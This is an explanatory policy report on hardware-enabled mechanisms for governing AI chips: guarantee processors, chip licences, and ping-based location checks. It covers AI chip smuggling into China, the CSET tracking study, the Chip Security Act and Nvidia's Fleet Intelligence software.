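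*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) has the more ambitious goal of letting governments that distrust each other make agreements about AI. It proposes placing a second processor, the "guarantee processor", beside the AI chip in a secure enclosure. This processor would handle everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, so it could keep a signed record of the chip's work and enforce rules on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that an owner could use the processor to make verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour.

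Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model using more than 10^27 operations. Each state's guarantee processors would produce signed reports of how much computation went into each model, without revealing the model or its data. The other state would check the signatures and compare the reports with a list of all the chips. The processors could also stop a run that reached the limit. Petrie and colleagues recommend publicly available designs for the guarantee processor, so that both sides can look for hidden functions. But neither state could rely on the totals if the other had chips missing from the list.

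### What exists and what remains a design

Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing hardware is commercially possible. But Intel's customers had little reason to spend millions of dollars to break the lock. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to use. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no basic research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

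| Mechanism | What existed by April 2026 | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote checks of a chip's identity and firmware | Commercial versions, including on the H100 | Near-term |
| Secure counting of operations | Counters on the H100, designed for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Licences that can disable an AI chip | Intel's product and detailed circuit designs | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | A design | Requires R&D |
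| Fixed sets enforced by the chip | Fast links within a group, but no enforced limit outside it | Speculative |

A guarantee processor or secure meter has to work across thousands of chips to cover a training run. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024, Nvidia's existing protections worked only for computations on a single chip, though the company planned to extend them. Nobody had measured how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip beside it. Its designers were confident that some version was feasible but expected early versions to be less secure.

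### Owners who attack their own chips

A government with thousands of chips and its own laboratories can study them for as long as it likes. In a response to the RAND and CNAS reports, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) argues that a HEM would have to be nearly perfect to be useful for long. Rohlf expects a determined state to find and exploit any weakness. The iPhone's security chip has held up well, but breaking into a phone is worth far less than escaping an export control regime.

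An attack costs more if the attacker has to repeat it for every chip. Ansari argues that physically altering thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state. A software flaw is more dangerous, because an attacker who finds it once can use it on every chip of that type. A weakness planted in the design or at the factory is also more dangerous than physical tampering. Rohlf likewise concludes that a hardware-enabled mechanism must make the attacker bear the expense again for each chip.

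Even a high cost per chip may not deter every attacker. At $5.60 per chip-hour, renting one H100 for 90 days costs about $12,000. If defeating the protection cost the same amount per chip, it would raise the price of a 90-day run on 32,000 chips from about $390 million to $780 million. That would deter many companies, but perhaps not a government that regarded the model as vital to its security. After two years of algorithmic progress at the rate used above, the same capability would need only 900 chips, and defeating the protection would add about $11 million.

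CNAS and Ansari reply that protections don't have to be unbreakable if tampering leaves evidence. A state that has signed a treaty risks being caught tampering when inspectors examine a sample of its chips, as it does when they check nuclear material. This is a good answer for chips declared under an agreement, but it does little for smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where to find them. Yet CNAS considers countering smuggling the most promising early use for HEMs.

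### Existing chips and distributed training

Manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips without these controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that new firmware could add operating licences to some of them, but that a state could very likely defeat the licences. It suggests adding security cameras, which would require access to the data centre.

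Older chips matter less as they wear out or fall behind. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years. CNAS estimates that developing the controls would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari reports that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If algorithms became six times as efficient every year for five and a half years, a result that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take about 5 × 10^21 at the end. A single H100 could do that in five months. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but HEMs that arrive so late could probably restrict only the most advanced models of their own time.

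Fixed sets face another difficulty because developers are learning to train models on groups of chips with slow connections between them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. An earlier US proposal would have limited each chip's communication outside its pod to less than one gigabyte per second. Sending 10 billion parameters every 38 minutes, at two bytes each, takes an average of about nine megabytes per second, less than 1% of that limit.

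It is unclear whether this approach can produce models as good as those from large, tightly connected clusters. If it can, fixed sets will lose most of their value. Licences would be less affected, because they limit each chip's work regardless of how the chip connects to others.

### Who controls the switch

Whoever issues the licences can disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A government could use that power to pressure another country in an unrelated dispute, or to silence companies and researchers at home. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who shut down the issuer could disable chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

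O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to voice calls. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip in August 2025, when it publicly rejected putting backdoors and kill switches in its chips. It said its products had neither and argued that a permanent weakness outside the owner's control would help hackers. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

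CNAS argues that hardware-enabled mechanisms need no backdoors or secret monitoring. The buyer would know about the licence from the start, and the chip could prove facts about its work without revealing the owner's data. This addresses the concern about secrecy, but a licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew is still a kind of kill switch. The draft US Chip Security Act would bar features that disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

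Petrie and colleagues would divide the power by requiring several governments to approve a licence. If all must agree, any one of them can stop the chips by withholding approval. Requiring only a majority prevents this, but a state in the minority could then lose the use of its own chips. Nobody has yet worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Buyers who distrust the controls can look for chips without them. Rohlf warns that hardware-enabled mechanisms offer no protection unless every comparable chip has one, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. CNAS replies that the few allied countries in the supply chain could jointly require the controls, but that would work only while Chinese chips remain clearly worse.

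Buyers' response will also depend on what other chips they can get. A company that can freely buy unrestricted chips gains nothing from a HEM and takes on the risk of a shutdown. A company in a country where exporters need a government licence to send advanced chips might accept a HEM if it meant faster or more certain delivery. American regulators would need to trust the controls before offering that exchange, and O'Gara and colleagues expect them to demand extremely high confidence before lifting any existing restriction.

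## Checking where exported chips are

A location check is a modest hardware-enabled mechanism, since it only helps to establish where a chip is and does not affect the chip's performance. It is meant to catch smuggling, which has continued despite the export controls. Of the hardware-enabled mechanisms, it is the one Congress is closest to requiring.

### How many chips smugglers take

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise explains that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives someone a chance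 to divert it. The factories are also outside the United States, which makes it harder for American police to notice or intercept a diverted chip.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three likely routes for chips into China: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million were also smuggled to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

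Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips, starting with the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (a faster chip counts as more than one H100) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then allows for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all China's AI compute, and it is 90% confident that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

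The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The total is about 600,000 if investigators have found half of it, and about 3 million if they have found a tenth. Epoch AI's upper figure implies that a little over 80% is undetected. The estimate of 450,000 counts individual chips over two years, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's higher median.

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, company disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources for this work as extremely limited. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but they can do that only where they already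 suspect diversion. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, BIS has no idea which ones to investigate first.

### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a message quickly enough, it must be nearby. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
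2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server works out the greatest possible distance to the chip. It uses half the time, because the signal had to travel there and back.

distance ≤ speed × time ÷ 2

The owner can't record an answer in advance, because the number is new each time, and another computer can't answer for the chip without the chip's key. In 2026, engineers worked on identifying each chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in its silicon, as an alternative to a stored key.

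Suppose a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 750 km away:

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would lower the limit from 750 km to 500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be in China under either limit. Any reply within 12 milliseconds would rule China out. But a circle with a radius of 750 km also includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

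A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because network congestion, indirect routes and the chip's own processing all add time. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Guangzhou or from a badly connected building in Kuala Lumpur. A chip that is switched off or offline sends no reply, whether it is in a smuggler's warehouse or waiting for its lawful owner to install it. The check can therefore rule out smuggling but can't prove it, and a regulator has to decide how long a chip can go without sending a quick reply before someone investigates.

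The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed such a system for AI chips in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* distinguishes between finding a chip that could be anywhere, which still posed unsolved problems, and showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is much easier. IAPS thought the easier check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It would need new software but probably no new hardware, and would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At about $37,500 a chip, the price implied by the Russian case, $1 million is the value of about 27 smuggled chips. Investigating chips that failed the check would cost extra.

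IAPS preferred timing to satellite positioning because GPS signals are easy to fake and often don't reach inside data centres. It warned that capable adversaries could still manipulate a timing system. For example, a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds can misjudge the distance when an owner has an unusually fast line. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light avoids this error but enlarges the circle the chip could be in. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s.

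### Which methods work, and at what cost

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET study of ways to locate exported chips. They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, software that keeps an inventory of chips, and three kinds of geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

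The trade-off is clearest among the three kinds of geolocation, because the two more precise methods are the ones that fail on security:

| Method | What it uses | Precision, according to IAPS | Meets all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | GPS signals | About 3 to 100 metres | No |
| Topology-based | Nearby transmitters or network connections | About 50 to 500 metres | No |
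| Ping-based | The time a signal takes to go there and back | About 10 to 1,000 km | Yes |

The CSET researchers then compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The ranking therefore holds under many different assumptions, though the figures come from a model, not a working system. The researchers also thought it impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

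CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of physical inspections. Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought 10,000 chips, and 9,400 of them reply quickly while 600 don't. An inspector can visit and ask to see some of the 600. If smugglers have taken them all, the first chip the inspector asks for will be missing. Without the pings, the inspector would have to draw 38 chips at random from the whole 10,000 to have a 90% chance of picking a missing one. The pings save even more work by showing inspectors which of many sites to visit.

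Inspectors also make up for some of the weaknesses of ping-based checks. CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Achieving that over fibre would require a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so the server would need to be very close. Even then, the check can't reliably distinguish between neighbouring data centres, so a company could pass its chips to another owner across town without being detected. Voltgrid News also relays a warning from the news site Tech Times that an adversary with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. The timing can be trusted only if the chip's secret key is secure, so owners who attack their own hardware are a problem here too.

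### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required AI chips in two export-control categories to have a "chip security mechanism", such as a periodic location check with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. IAPS had discussed region locking, a harsher response in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, much as some printers reject cartridges sold in another region.

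The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time. It would cover chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. It would therefore not cover a chip that a smuggler has already installed in China unless the chip moved again.

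The committee's text of the bill, which people often describe as a tracking mandate, lets Commerce choose the mechanism. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce could therefore rely on inspections alone, without timing signals to locate chips.

Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that the word "periodic" would allow inspections on a predictable schedule, giving an owner time to move incriminating equipment. Nuclear inspectors reduce this risk with random or short-notice visits. The wording allows Commerce to order surprise inspections but doesn't require it to. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones. The current deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster.

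In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

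Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill and that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress was expected to release the bill within days but had not yet passed it. If the one-year deadline survives and the president signs the bill at the end of December, Commerce will have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

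Faisal describes the measure as a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Inventory software failed CSET's security test, so if Commerce accepted it on its own, exporters could comply with the law using a method that a determined smuggler could defeat.

### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in private conversations with Nvidia, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the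 company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. One sponsor's memory of private conversations is weak evidence, but Nvidia's own products now provide better evidence that some form of location check is feasible.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions that manufacturers have sold. Nvidia also said it would keep sending people to customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

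Fleet Intelligence uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), so neoclouds have no reason to refuse it over the cost of a licence. But Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not the older H100. Others have demonstrated delay-based checks on the H100, so this appears to be a limit of Nvidia's product rather than of the method.

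Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The announcement also left out companies that buy chips for their own use, so a smuggler could avoid the requirement by posing as one. A legal duty on every exported chip would cover both kinds of buyer. Fleet Intelligence shows that checks can work with customers who cooperate, but it provides much less evidence about the customers who prompted the bill, those who are trying to cheat.

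Some supporters of the Chip Security Act have a financial interest in it. GeoComply sells location checks to companies that export AI hardware, and offers them demonstrations on its page *Location verification for export controls*. In February 2026, when the Act had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House, GeoComply and the organisation ASF published a paper supporting it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that smugglers depend on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its true location. The argument is sound, and CSET reached a similar conclusion about the value of checking. But a company that would profit from a mandate is a poor judge of how well its technology would perform against a hostile owner. Chipmakers have the opposite interest, because they would have to build the system and answer for its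 failures.

### A permitted place with a forbidden user

A chip can stay where its exporter sent it and still serve a customer that US rules are meant to exclude. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a ping the same way in both cases. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations. That objection is weaker against ping-based checks, since a regulator needs only an occasional reply from each chip.

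IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate tasks. A regulator would need customer checks to learn who was renting the chip in Singapore, and some record of the computation to learn what the chip was doing. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes customer checks more urgent, because whether an exporter needs a licence can now depend on who will rent the chips. Stricter location checks could even make renting more attractive to a Chinese developer, since chips in a lawful data centre abroad would pass the checks that catch smuggled ones.
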